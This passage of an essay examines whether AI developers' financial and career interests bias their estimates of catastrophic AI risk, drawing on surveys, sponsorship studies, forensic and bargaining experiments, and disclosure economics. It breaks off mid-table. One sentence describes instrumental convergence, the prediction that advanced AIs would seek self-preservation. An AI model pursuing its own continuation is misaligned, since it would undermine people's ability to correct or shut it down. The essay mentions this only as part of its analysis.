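|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
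| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

People in industry were slightly more inclined than academics to call the risks overstated, as one would expect given their interests. Those interests don't explain why they were also the least inclined to call safety work a waste of time. Neither difference means much, because at most 18 respondents worked in industry, and with so few people a gap of 0.3 points could easily arise by chance.

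The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is too large to be chance, even with at most ten safety researchers taking part. It also fits their interest, since their jobs depend on the problem being serious. But most of them came from a single fellowship for people who want to work on AI safety, where Field was also based, and someone who thought the risk was overstated would be unlikely to have applied. Field instead emphasises knowledge, because the least worried respondents knew the least about basic AI safety ideas such as instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AIs with very different aims would all seek things like self-preservation. That explanation has the same difficulty, since people who are already worried are more likely to read about the subject.

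For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in 2025 to rate 24 risks using the Delphi method. The experts answered anonymously over three rounds, and between rounds they could revise their answers after seeing one another's ratings and reasons. On average they gave AI with dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations carried on as usual. This figure is not comparable with the 5% for extinction, because any loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe.

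Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some panellists may work for organisations with commercial or policy interests in AI, but argue that anonymity and averaging limit the effect of any individual's interest. One person does have little effect on an average of 100 answers, since exaggerating by 50 percentage points moves it by only half a point. But averaging cancels biases only when they point in different directions. If 60 of the 100 answers lean the same way by 10 points each, the average moves by six points. Readers also cannot tell from the pooled results whether panellists with a commercial interest answered differently from the rest.

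### Why equal answers do not show that jobs have no effect

People choose employers partly by what they already believe, which can hide an effect of employment on risk estimates as easily as it can make one appear where there is none. Suppose that researchers who join a safety-minded AI company initially put the chance of catastrophe at 15%, while those who stay in universities put it at 10%. If working at the company gradually lowers the first group's estimate to 10%, a survey will find no difference between the groups, even though the job has cut its employees' estimates by a third.

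Opinions can also differ widely among people who have no such job. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a median estimate of around 50% for extinction or disempowerment before the event, ten times that of the AI researchers in 2023. The question differed a little and more than two years had passed, but the main reason is probably that worried people go to events about existential risk. If an interest in the subject can produce a gap that large, a difference of a few points between two groups of employees is weak evidence that their salaries affected their estimates.

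"Industry" is also a broad category. It includes people who build fraud detectors for banks and gain nothing if the public fears or trusts the next frontier model. Only a few companies build frontier models, so their staff are probably a small part of any general survey. The largest collection of their views is *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that 1,171 employees of these companies signed in July 2026. It describes a "real risk" that AI development will accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". The signatories asked the US government to help develop the tools for a slowdown, not to begin one. The signatures show that many people at these companies are willing to express concern publicly. They don't show how many colleagues disagreed, or what the signatories would have thought if they worked elsewhere.

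An anonymous answer also differs greatly from a company's published assessment. A researcher loses nothing by typing 20% into a web form, whereas a system card may affect a release date, a lawsuit and the share price, and managers can change its wording. Even an employee's public estimate may be misread outside the company. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), people inside a laboratory may use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, although hardly anyone outside would accept that risk from a plane or a drug.

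Following the same people as they change jobs would avoid much of the selection problem, but so far there are only anecdotes. Geoffrey Hinton spoke much more freely about the danger after he left Google. Paul Christiano joined the board and safety committee of OpenAI, his former employer, on 9 September 2026. According to Axios, he wrote that if people build superintelligence without better alignment "we will permanently lose control of it", and that most people could then die. He had evidently not softened his view to get the position, but a statement from his first day cannot show whether several years on the board will change it.

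Another approach is to compare specialists' estimates with those of people who have no career in AI. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports on a 2022 tournament that brought AI specialists together with superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. The gap alone does not show that the specialists exaggerate because their work depends on the subject. The superforecasters were further from the truth on another of the tournament's questions, whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. They put the chance at about 2% and the specialists at about 9%, and AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

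### Company money in AI research

Studies of funding within AI research have mostly measured which papers receive attention, not whether their conclusions suit the sponsor. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, searched the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences for companies that had funded the work. The industry-funded share rose from under 2% in the mid-2010s to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. They treat these figures as a lower bound, and counting papers by authors who work at companies gives higher shares.

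Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of the industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. Industry-funded papers also cited one another more than expected. This is evidence that companies influence what the field pays attention to, though part of it has an innocent explanation. Companies can pay for more computing power than universities can, and other researchers cite the resulting tools.

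A company can change what a field knows by funding some subjects more than others, even if it doesn't change any paper's conclusions. Language processing and computer vision, which are both commercially valuable, made up 58% of the industry-funded papers. If money draws good researchers to those subjects, fewer will study accidents or misuse, and there will be less evidence of danger even if every published result is correct. Gnewuch and Ruas also cite an earlier count in which 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social effects in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company. That count is closer to the subject of risk, but it doesn't cover what the papers concluded.

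Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a case in which the choice of measurement affected the conclusion. Researchers at Twitter (now X) tested whether notes written by users reduced the spread of misleading posts. They found that sharing fell meaningfully after a note appeared. But most of the sharing had happened before the notes appeared, so the effect on total sharing would have been much smaller. Both measurements are legitimate, and the one the researchers chose made the company's product look better. This is a single case from social media, chosen by critics, so it cannot show how common the problem is.

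Finding out whether employment and funding change estimates of risk would require comparing many company studies with independent studies of the same questions. Independent researchers often cannot do those studies because the companies control the data, and that control also makes bias more likely.

### Drugs and passive smoking

In medicine, companies and independent scientists often study the same kinds of treatment, so researchers can compare their conclusions. The Cochrane review *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined evidence from 75 papers that made this comparison for drugs and medical devices. Industry-sponsored studies reported favourable results 27% more often than other studies and reached favourable conclusions 34% more often. If half of the other studies favoured the treatment, about 64% of sponsored studies would report favourable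 results and 67% would reach favourable conclusions.

The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. The difference in findings may come from choices that those checks miss, such as comparing a new drug with a weak dose of an old one, or leaving a disappointing trial unpublished. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their own results less often. For AI, this suggests that readers should pay more attention to the test results in a system card than to how the summary describes them.

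There are two reasons to be cautious about applying these numbers to AI. First, companies may sponsor trials of the drugs they have most reason to think will work, in which case part of the difference reflects better drugs rather than bias. Second, the strong evidence is about benefits, while an AI risk assessment is about harm. Lundh and colleagues found only four papers that compared how often sponsored and other studies reported favourable results on harms. Sponsored studies did so an estimated 37% more often, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 36% less often to almost three times as often, so the result is compatible with no effect.

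The best-known result on harm comes from tobacco and is much more extreme. Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, collected 106 such reviews. Two assessors graded the quality of each article without knowing who had written it or what Barnes and Bero were testing. Of the 31 reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with ten of the 75 reviews by other authors (13%). After controlling for article quality, topic, year and peer review, Barnes and Bero found that a tie to the industry was the only factor that predicted the conclusion.

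This is a warning about reviews in particular, because the reviewers could read much the same studies and reached opposite conclusions by selecting and weighing them differently. Judgments about AI catastrophe also depend heavily on weighing indirect evidence. But tobacco companies were running a campaign to create doubt, and could seek out scientists who already agreed with them. They also had no way to make smoke harmless, so almost any admission threatened the whole business. An AI company can often respond to bad news about a model by adding safeguards or delaying its release, so admitting a problem threatens its business less. The gap between 94% and 13% is therefore better read as an example of how severe bias can be than as an estimate of the bias in a typical system card.

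Neither study can distinguish between funding that changes scientists' opinions and funders choosing scientists whose opinions already suit them. The public may be equally misled either way, but the remedies differ. If a company's bias comes mainly from whom it hires, paying the same people differently will not remove it.

### The forensic experiment

American courts often hear from psychologists and psychiatrists about whether a sex offender is likely to offend again, and the prosecution and the defence each hire their own. Experts for the prosecution were known to give higher risk scores in real cases, but lawyers may simply choose experts whose opinions they like. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013) describes an experiment in which Daniel Murrie, a forensic psychologist at the University of Virginia, and his colleagues ruled out such selection by assigning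 experts to a side at random.

Murrie and colleagues offered practising experts training in two standard methods of scoring risk, in return for paid work later. When the experts came back, each briefly met a lawyer who was part of the experiment and claimed to represent either the prosecution or the defence. In all, 108 experts then scored the same offenders from the same files, and the researchers paid them regardless of their scores.

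One of the methods, the Psychopathy Checklist, requires a good deal of judgment. The expert gives the offender 0, 1 or 2 points on each of 20 traits, such as a lack of remorse. The other method, the Static-99R, relies mostly on facts from the record, such as the offender's age and number of previous convictions.

Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. On the Psychopathy Checklist, the difference was clear in three of the four cases and reached 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference that large means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, instead of 50%. Differences on the Static-99R mostly went the same way but were smaller.

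This is the most relevant experiment for AI risk, because the participants were trained professionals judging danger. A brief meeting and a day's pay were enough to change their scores, and the incentive can be stronger for an AI company's employee, who may have worked there for years, own shares and count her colleagues as friends. The contrast between the two methods suggests that allegiance would affect a judgment about whether a model could replace a rare weapons expert much more than it would affect an automated count of the security flaws the model finds.

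The result applies only partly to AI risk. An expert in a lawsuit knows that someone on the other side will argue the opposite, and may feel entitled to favour the side that hired her. An AI company's safety team has no official opponent, and some of its members took the job to find problems. The size of the effect also depends on the available evidence. Psychologists have followed thousands of offenders to learn which traits predict new crimes, and allegiance could still sway their estimates. Nobody has records of past AI catastrophes, so allegiance can probably sway estimates of AI risk more.

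Murrie and colleagues had no neutral group, so their experiment cannot show whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defence's too low, or both. Not all the experts were biased. Even where the difference was largest, if one expert were picked at random from each side, the defence expert would give the higher score about a quarter of the time, so knowing who hired an expert is not enough to predict her opinion.

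### Self-serving judgments in bargaining

The forensic experts might have known the neutral score and adjusted it to please the lawyer. The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein, with several colleagues, tested whether people also deceive themselves, in work the two review in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997). Students read 27 pages of material from a real Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. In each pair, one student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and they negotiated a settlement for small amounts of real money. If they failed to settle, an actual judge's decision set the payment. Delay cost both of them money.

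Before negotiating, each student privately guessed what the judge had awarded and earned a bonus if the guess was close, so they had a reason to be accurate rather than to bluff. Even so, students playing the motorcyclist guessed about $14,500 more on average than those playing the driver.

Another version of the experiment varied when the students learned their roles. Pairs that learned them before reading the case made guesses that differed by about $18,600, and 28% of these pairs failed to reach a settlement. When pairs read the same material first and learned their roles afterwards, their guesses differed by only about $6,900, and 6% failed to settle. Students who already knew their roles had apparently interpreted the evidence in their own favour as they read it, so they believed the guesses they made.

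This weakens the argument that an anonymous survey shows what people in industry would think if they had no conflict of interest. Anonymity removes the reason to lie, but it doesn't change how someone has read the evidence for years. AI employees are nearly always in the same position as the students who learned their roles first, because they know whose model they are testing before they see the results.

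The students were amateurs playing for a few dollars, but Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein found a similar pattern among experienced negotiators in *Choosing the Wrong Pond* (1996). They asked the heads of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which nearby districts were comparable to their own. The districts the unions named paid teachers about $700 a year more than those the boards named. Each side had picked comparisons that supported its case in pay negotiations.

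The choice of comparison matters even more when a harm has no precedent. Someone who estimates the danger of advanced AI has to decide whether AI is more like electricity, nuclear weapons or the arrival of a more intelligent species, and the estimate depends heavily on that choice. No data can settle it the way the judge's actual award settled the students' guesses. An interest could therefore influence the comparison, and so the estimate, even if every later step is reasonable.

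### When the interest points both ways

Each participant in these experiments had a reason to lean in one direction. The prosecution's expert had a reason to find the offender dangerous, and the student playing the driver had a reason to expect a small award. AI companies have reasons both to overstate and to understate danger, so the experiments suggest that their staff's bias will depend on the task. An engineer deciding whether a finished model needs costly safeguards has a reason to judge its dangerous abilities as limited, while a colleague describing the same abilities to investors has a reason to judge them as impressive.

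A company does not delay a product or gain a customer because an employee answers a general survey question about human extinction with 10% instead of 5%. The equal medians in industry and academia are therefore compatible with a strong bias in decisions about particular models, and the forensic experiment gives us reason to look for bias there.

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of this, but researchers could run one. They could give professional AI evaluators the same test results and transcripts, and randomly tell some that the developer had hired them and others that a regulator had. A third group, with no client, would provide the neutral comparison that the forensic experiment lacked. Each evaluator would judge whether the model had crossed a safety threshold and how its abilities compared with a rival model's. If evaluators' bias depends on what would help their client on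 each question, those who thought they worked for the developer should place the model further below the threshold than the neutral group did, but further ahead of the rival.

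## How far to discount what an interested source says

An AI company's interests may bias its assessment of its own model, but a reader who cannot test the model still has to decide how much of the assessment to believe. How far to discount a statement depends on what kind of statement it is and on what the company would have said if the truth were different.

### When a speaker's motives matter

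*Genetic Fallacy* (2018) explains that judging whether a claim is true solely by its origin is a genetic fallacy. When the judgment rests on the speaker's interests, the fallacy is called a circumstantial ad hominem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of factory owners whose studies show that their pollution is within the law. The finding suits the owners, but the studies may be sound.

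Motives matter much more when the speaker's word is the only evidence. The seventeenth-century chemist Robert Boyle compared testimony to an arrow from a longbow, whose force depends on the archer's strength, and argument to an arrow from a crossbow, which has the same force even if a child shoots it (Futility Closet's *Making Cases* (2018) gives Samuel Johnson's paraphrase). A company's risk report usually contains both testimony and argument. If the company publishes its test questions, the model's answers and the scoring rules, a rival can repeat the test, and the company's motives hardly matter. But readers have to rely on the honesty and judgment of the company's experts if it writes only that they judged a risk "very low".

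Douglas Walton, a philosopher who studied fallacies, thought that pointing out a speaker's interest could be a reasonable move in an argument. In *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, Krabbe and Walton (1993) imagine that Wilma tells Bob people exaggerate the problem of acid rain, and Bob replies that she sits on the board of a coal company. They think Bob has made a useful point, especially if Wilma hadn't disclosed her position. But his point doesn't settle the matter, because she might answer it by citing an independent agency that reached the same conclusion.

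Bob could have challenged Wilma even if she had called acid rain a serious problem, by asking why she works for a company that causes it. Critics of AI companies can likewise find a motive for either a warning or a reassurance, so pointing out the motive is not enough to refute either one.

David Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, describes a Canadian climate scientist who showed an audience a slide stating that nearly all criticism of climate predictions was backed by people with much to lose if policies changed. Hitchcock asked whether he meant this as a warning to examine the critics' arguments carefully, and the scientist said that was exactly the point. Hitchcock argues that an allegation of bias can rightly put listeners on their guard, though it cannot prove anyone wrong.

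### How much a warning should change an estimate

Being on one's guard is vague, and probability theory can make it more exact. Hahn, Harris and Corner, in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, point out that traditional ways of evaluating arguments ignore the reliability of the source, whereas a Bayesian approach can include it. Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the statement = odds before it × likelihood ratio

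The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a source is to make a statement if the danger is real than if it is not. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 9. A source that profits from alarm then warns her about the model. If the source would give this warning with probability 0.9 when the danger is real and 0.6 when it is not, the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5. Her odds become 1.5 to 9, a probability of 1.5 ÷ 10.5, or about 14%.

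The table shows the same calculation for other sources, assuming that each either warns or reassures. All the probabilities of warning are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for real sources.

| Source | Warns if danger is real | Warns if it is not | Ratio for a warning | Estimate after a warning | Estimate after reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profits from alarm | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 14% | 3% |
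| Disinterested | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7 | 44% | 4% |
| Profits from calm | 0.4 | 0.02 | 20 | 69% | 6% |
| Equally likely to profit from alarm or from calm | 0.65 | 0.31 | 2.1 | 19% | 5% |

The warning from the source that profits from alarm raises the reader's estimate only from 10% to 14%, but it does not lower it. If she ignored the warning completely, her estimate would stay at 10%, not fall to zero. To end up lower, she would have to think the source more likely to warn when there is no danger than when there is. People who dismiss the risk of AI because companies profit from talking about it often make the mistake of lowering their estimate when they have reason only to discount the warning. Kevin Klement, a philosopher who has written on the genetic fallacy, argues that reasoning from a belief's origins is much more likely to be sound when it supports the belief than when it counts against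 it. A reliable origin is a reason to think the belief true, while an unreliable one usually just leaves it unsupported.

Statements against interest have the largest effect. A warning from the source that profits from calm raises the estimate to 69%, while its reassurance lowers it only to 6%, because it would probably have offered reassurance anyway. American courts usually exclude second-hand reports of what someone said, but for similar reasons they can admit some statements so damaging to the absent speaker that a reasonable person would have made them only if she believed them.

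The 69% estimate depends heavily on assuming that this source would almost never raise a false alarm. If it did so 10% of the time instead of 2%, the ratio would fall from 20 to 4 and the estimate to 31%. A company might admit a fault in its model because a journalist was about to report it, or because the admission makes the rest of its report more believable, and either motive would make the admission weaker evidence.

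The reader also has to know whether the source profits from alarm or from calm. In the last row of the table, she thinks the two equally likely, so she averages the probabilities in the rows for those two cases. The warning then raises her estimate to 19%, compared with 69% if she had known that the source profits from calm. The warning also tells her about the source. A source that profits from alarm gives warnings much more readily, so after hearing one she should think it about 92% likely that the source profits from alarm. Olsson, a philosopher at Lund University, and colleagues examined this use of a message's content to judge its source, both in theory and in experiments.

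Critics disagree about whether AI companies profit more from alarm about AI risk or from reassurance, but a reader assessing a particular statement needs to know only which of the two benefits the company in that case.

These calculations depend on the probabilities put into them, and someone who wants a particular answer can choose numbers that produce it. For the source that profits from alarm, the probability of a false warning matters most. If it is 0.8, a warning raises the estimate to 11%, and if it is 0.3, to 25%. Raising the probability of a warning when the risk is real from 0.9 to 1 would take the estimate only from 14% to 16%. A reader who can ask only one question about a source should therefore ask how often it would make the same claim if the claim were false.

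### Sources that repeat one another

A second warning from another disinterested source would raise the reader's estimate from 44% to 84%, because she would multiply her odds by seven again. This is correct only if the second source reached its conclusion independently. If it merely repeated the first, it would have warned her whether or not the danger was real, so its ratio is 1 and her estimate stays at 44%. Likewise, two independent reassurances from disinterested sources would lower an estimate of 10% to about 1%, but if the second merely repeated the first, the estimate would fall only to 4%.

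The philosopher Alvin Goldman discusses this problem in *Experts* (2001), for novices who have to choose between experts. He argues that a follower who would agree with a guru whether or not the guru was right gives the novice no additional evidence. David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general. A follower's agreement sometimes adds evidence, for example if the follower would have left the guru after a bad mistake.

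Most real cases are in between. Suppose that half the time the second source repeats the first, and otherwise it judges for itself. After the first warning, the chance that the second source also warns is 85% if the danger is real and 55% if it is not, a ratio of about 1.5. A second warning then raises the reader's estimate from 44% to 55%.

Sources can depend on each other without copying. Two safety organisations may have the same funder, and their researchers may be friends who would find it awkward to disagree. Two AI companies may both want to discourage the same law. Unconnected commentators may have read the same system card, in which case a mistake in it will mislead them all. A reader can allow for this by counting separate pieces of evidence instead of the people who cite them, so that ten articles about one company's test of a model count as one test.

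### Words that cost nothing

So far the probabilities have described a source's habits. Economists also ask what a source would choose to say if it knew its audience was sceptical. Their model of cheap talk covers statements that carry no direct penalty for the speaker and that the audience cannot check. The classic analysis, *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), shows that a biased speaker in this position can convey only rough information, and that the audience generally does better when its interests are closer to the speaker's.

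Suppose a company knows how dangerous its model is on a scale from 0 to 100, while readers think every score equally likely. The company wants readers to believe a score 10 points below the true one, but not that the model is completely safe, perhaps because careless customers would cause accidents. If readers took its numbers literally, it would report 40 when the score was 50. Once they learned to add 10, it would report 30 instead, and soon its exact numbers would be meaningless.

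A choice between two words can still work. Suppose the company says "low" for any score below 70 and "high" for any score above it. Readers who hear "low" will assume a score of 35, the middle of that range, and those who hear "high" will assume 85. At a true score of 75, the company would like them to believe 65. That is 20 points from 85 and 30 points from 35, so it honestly says "high". At 65 it would like them to believe 55, which is closer to 35 than to 85, so it says "low". The company has no reason to lie at any score, but readers can no longer distinguish a score of 5 from a score of 65.

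If the company wanted readers to believe a score only two points below the truth, it could use up to five such words. If it wanted them to believe a score 25 or more points below the truth, even two words would fail, because it would always choose the reassuring one. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024), cheap talk can reveal everything when the speaker and the audience want exactly the same thing, but it reveals nothing when their interests are completely opposed.

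In a 2006 laboratory study, Hongbin Cai and Joseph Tao-Yi Wang found that speakers told more of the truth, and listeners trusted them more, than the theory predicts.

The parts of a risk report that outsiders cannot check are close to cheap talk. When Anthropic raised its assessment of one risk from "very low" to "low" without attaching numbers, it used the rough language that the theory of cheap talk predicts. An honest assessor who is unsure would also avoid precise numbers, so this is not evidence of bias. But it does suggest that asking a company for a percentage instead of an adjective would not help much if readers still couldn't check it.

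### Facts that outsiders can check

A company has fewer options when it can withhold facts but would be caught lying about them. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, uses the example of a seller with a box that might hold up to 100 apples. If he says it holds at least six, buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven". If he says nothing, they should assume the box is empty. Milgrom (1981) published a similar result in *Good News and Bad News*.

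Suppose five AI companies have each tested a model for danger and scored 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where 5 is the most dangerous. If none of them publishes its score, readers assume that each scored the average, 3. The companies that scored 1 and 2 look worse than they are, so they publish. Readers then assume a score of 4 for each of the three silent companies, so the one that scored 3 publishes. The average for the last two is 4.5, so the company that scored 4 publishes as well. Only the company that scored 5 has nothing to gain by publishing, and readers can infer its score from its silence.

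This result, which economists call unravelling, is the best theoretical reason to trust the checkable parts of a company's report, and also a reason to notice what is missing. If a company published its model's score on a test of biological weapons knowledge last year but leaves it out this year, a reader should suspect that the new score is more worrying.

Unravelling requires readers who are suspicious enough of silence. Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found in laboratory experiments that people often are not. Participants with bad results tended not to disclose them, and the participants on the other side assumed the hidden results were better than they were. A company that leaves out an embarrassing test may therefore get away with it, contrary to the theory.

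Readers also need to know what the company wants. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a single interested source may be enough if the decision-maker is sophisticated and knows which facts to ask about and what the source prefers. An AI company might leave out a hacking test because its model did alarmingly well, which would worry regulators, or because it did badly, which would disappoint investors. Unless readers know which audience the company had in mind, they cannot tell which result to assume.

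### When silence proves little

The chain also breaks if outsiders cannot be sure that the company has the information at all. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, gave this uncertainty among investors as one explanation for why managers keep quiet about facts that would affect their company's share price but not its future earnings.

Suppose 50 of 100 companies ran the test, and readers cannot tell which. The tested companies' scores are spread evenly from 1 (safest) to 5 (most dangerous), and the untested models would have scored 3 on average. The 20 companies that scored 4 or 5 keep quiet, as do the 50 that have no result. Readers should assume an average score of about 3.4 for these 70 silent companies, so a company that scored 5 would look much safer than it is. Readers also could not fairly accuse that company of hiding a result, because most silent companies have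 no result.

*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* studies the same problem and discusses Alberto Gonzales, the US attorney general who repeatedly told senators in 2007 that he could not recall events they asked him about. The senators were unsure what had happened and what he knew about it. An AI company that says it has seen no evidence of a dangerous ability, without saying how hard it looked, leaves readers in a similar position.

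The biggest weakness of voluntary risk reports is probably that outsiders rarely know which tests a company has run on a model, or how many versions of a test it tried before choosing one to publish. A company could largely solve this problem by listing every test it ran, including those whose results it withholds, so that readers could judge which missing results should concern them.

Companies would still sometimes withhold information for innocent reasons, because disclosing it could do harm. A full account of how a model helped design a pathogen might help someone else do it, and details of a company's safeguards might help people get around them. In such cases the company could show the results to a reviewer its readers trust, though readers would then have to rely on that reviewer's judgment and independence.

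Many statements in a risk report fall between cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, and claims that can be fully checked. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places most real communication in this middle range, where lying is possible but carries a penalty. A false sentence in a share prospectus can lead to a lawsuit, while a hopeful adjective in a blog post almost never does. In the paper's model, speakers exaggerate in the direction of their interest, and listeners who understand this can correct for much of the exaggeration. A reader should therefore give somewhat more weight to what a company says when a lie could cost it money.

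### Acts that an insincere company would avoid

A company that cannot prove its concern with words may be able to show it by accepting a loss. The economist Michael Spence developed the theory of such costly signals in the 1970s, using education as his main example. Employers can treat a degree as a sign of ability if less able people would find it too much trouble to earn one, even if the course teaches nothing useful.

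The same reasoning applies to a company that delays a model. Suppose the delay costs it $2 billion in sales and earns it a reputation for care worth $1 billion. A company that believes the model is dangerous also expects the delay to save it $3 billion in accidents and lawsuits, so it expects to come out $2 billion ahead. A company that thinks the model is safe expects no such saving and would lose $1 billion by delaying, so it releases the model. Observers can then conclude that a company that delays believes its model is dangerous.

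If the reputation were worth $3 billion instead, both companies would gain by delaying, even though the delay would cost just as much as before, and observers could not tell from it which company was worried. A large loss therefore makes a signal credible only if an insincere company would not have accepted it. If investors pushed up Anthropic's shares in November because it had postponed its next model, a company with no concern about safety might have postponed a model too.

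A guarantee can also be convincing. Grossman points out that buyers cannot easily check how well a car is built, but can see whether it breaks down. The maker can offer a warranty against breakdowns, and buyers should be suspicious of a seller who offers less than full cover. An AI company could likewise promise to pay for any damage its model causes by breaking into computers, without making victims prove the company was careless. The promise would be expensive for a company that privately expected such attacks.

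Such a guarantee would be harder to interpret than a car warranty. Grossman assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the product, but the damage from an AI model also depends on who uses it and for what. A careful company might refuse to offer full cover because it worries more about misuse by customers than about faults in the model. A guarantee is also worth only as much as the company can pay, and a guarantee against human extinction is worthless because no one would survive to claim on it. For that risk, readers therefore have to rely on what a company gives up in advance.

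### Opposed advocates

Courts deal with interested parties by hearing from both sides. Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole explained one advantage of this in *Advocates* (1999). They considered the case where nobody can pay people directly for how thoroughly they search for evidence, so their reward depends on the decision that follows from what they present.

A regulator deciding whether to tighten an AI company's safeguards, loosen them or leave them alone might hire one investigator, whose career benefits only if the investigation leads to a change. If he finds evidence for loosening the safeguards, he has no reason to look for evidence for tightening them, because the two would cancel out and leave the safeguards as they were. He has no preference between tightening and loosening, but the regulator would get a fuller picture from two biased investigators, one who gained from tighter safeguards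 and one who gained from looser ones, because each would have a reason to keep looking.

Competition between sources also makes it harder to hide things. Gentzkow and Kamenica credit Milgrom and Roberts with the point that the whole truth comes out if, whatever it is, someone who can prove it wants it known. A campaigner would want people to know if a model is dangerous, and its maker would want them to know if it is safe. The reader then needs less expertise and less suspicion, because each side will point out what the other has left out.

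Hearing from two opposed interested sources helps a reader find the truth only if both sides can prove what they say. The debate about AI mostly fails this condition because the companies hold most of the evidence. Critics can point out weak arguments in a published report, but they cannot produce a test result they have never seen. A public quarrel between a company and a campaign group may therefore consist of claims the reader cannot verify from either side, and a reader who takes a position halfway between them has no good reason to expect the truth to be there.

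More advocates do not always produce more evidence, even when they all have access. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* finds that a decision-maker may prefer to consult only one biased expert, even if others with the opposite bias are available. Searching for evidence takes effort, and an expert may put in less if she knows that others are searching too. Palumbo (2000) argues in *Decision Rules and Optimal Delegation of Information Acquisition* that the best arrangement also depends on how much freedom the decision-maker has. When she has a lot, as a regulator deciding which risks are acceptable would, it is better to leave the search to the interested parties.

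The theory supports giving the raw results behind a company's risk report to someone who would gain by finding a mistake, because that person's bias would help offset the company's. The reviewer's conclusions would still need checking, since the reviewer would have as much reason to exaggerate a flaw as the company has to overlook it.

### A procedure for readers

The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* suggests that people without technical knowledge ask whether they can follow the arguments, which experts seem more credible, which side has more experts, what interests the experts have and how often the experts have been right. Track records are of little use for judging predictions of extinction, but some forecasters have made other predictions about AI that readers can already check. The following steps adapt these questions to a claim about AI risk, such as a company's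 statement that its new model is very unlikely to help a novice make a biological weapon.

1. Write down what the claim says and how likely it seemed before the company made it. "Very unlikely to help a novice" says nothing about trained biologists.
2. Look for the parts that someone else could check, and whether anyone has. Start with a part you already know something about. Hu and Ho, in *Common sense reasoning about credibility*, argue that people need some shared knowledge as an anchor before they can judge a source's expertise and intentions.
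3. For anything that rests on the company's word, work out which answer would have suited it on this particular question. If that is unclear, assume that it could be either, and change your estimate less.
4. Ask how likely the company would have been to say the same thing if it were false. If the answer is "almost as likely", stay close to your original estimate.
5. Check what is missing. Compare the report with the company's previous one, and see whether it lists the tests that were run or only those with results.
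6. Look for something the company did that it would have avoided if it were insincere, such as paying for safeguards that its own rules did not require.
7. Before counting anyone who agrees, find out whether they have evidence of their own.
8. Do the same for the company's critics. A campaigner who calls the report a whitewash may also be saying what she would have said whatever the tests had found.

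## What has been shown to reduce the effect of conflicts of interest

Readers would be better off with a less biased assessment than with a biased one they have to discount. Most of the evidence on how to reduce bias comes from medicine, finance and pollution control, where researchers can often compare an assessment with the truth.

### Disclosure

Disclosure is usually the first remedy people propose, partly because nobody has to give anything up. It helps only if readers can correct for how far the interest has shifted the advice, and if disclosure doesn't make the advice worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this by having people estimate the value of jars of coins with help from advisers.

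Their 147 participants, students at Carnegie Mellon University, played either advisers or estimators. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and wrote down a value, for which they could earn up to $5 if they were accurate. The researchers paid some advisers for the estimator's accuracy too, and paid the others up to $5.50 if the estimate came out too high. Some estimators saw a note in large bold type under the suggestion that explained how the adviser earned money. Cain, in a dissertation also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives these averages for jars with an average value of $18.16:

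| | No conflict | Undisclosed conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

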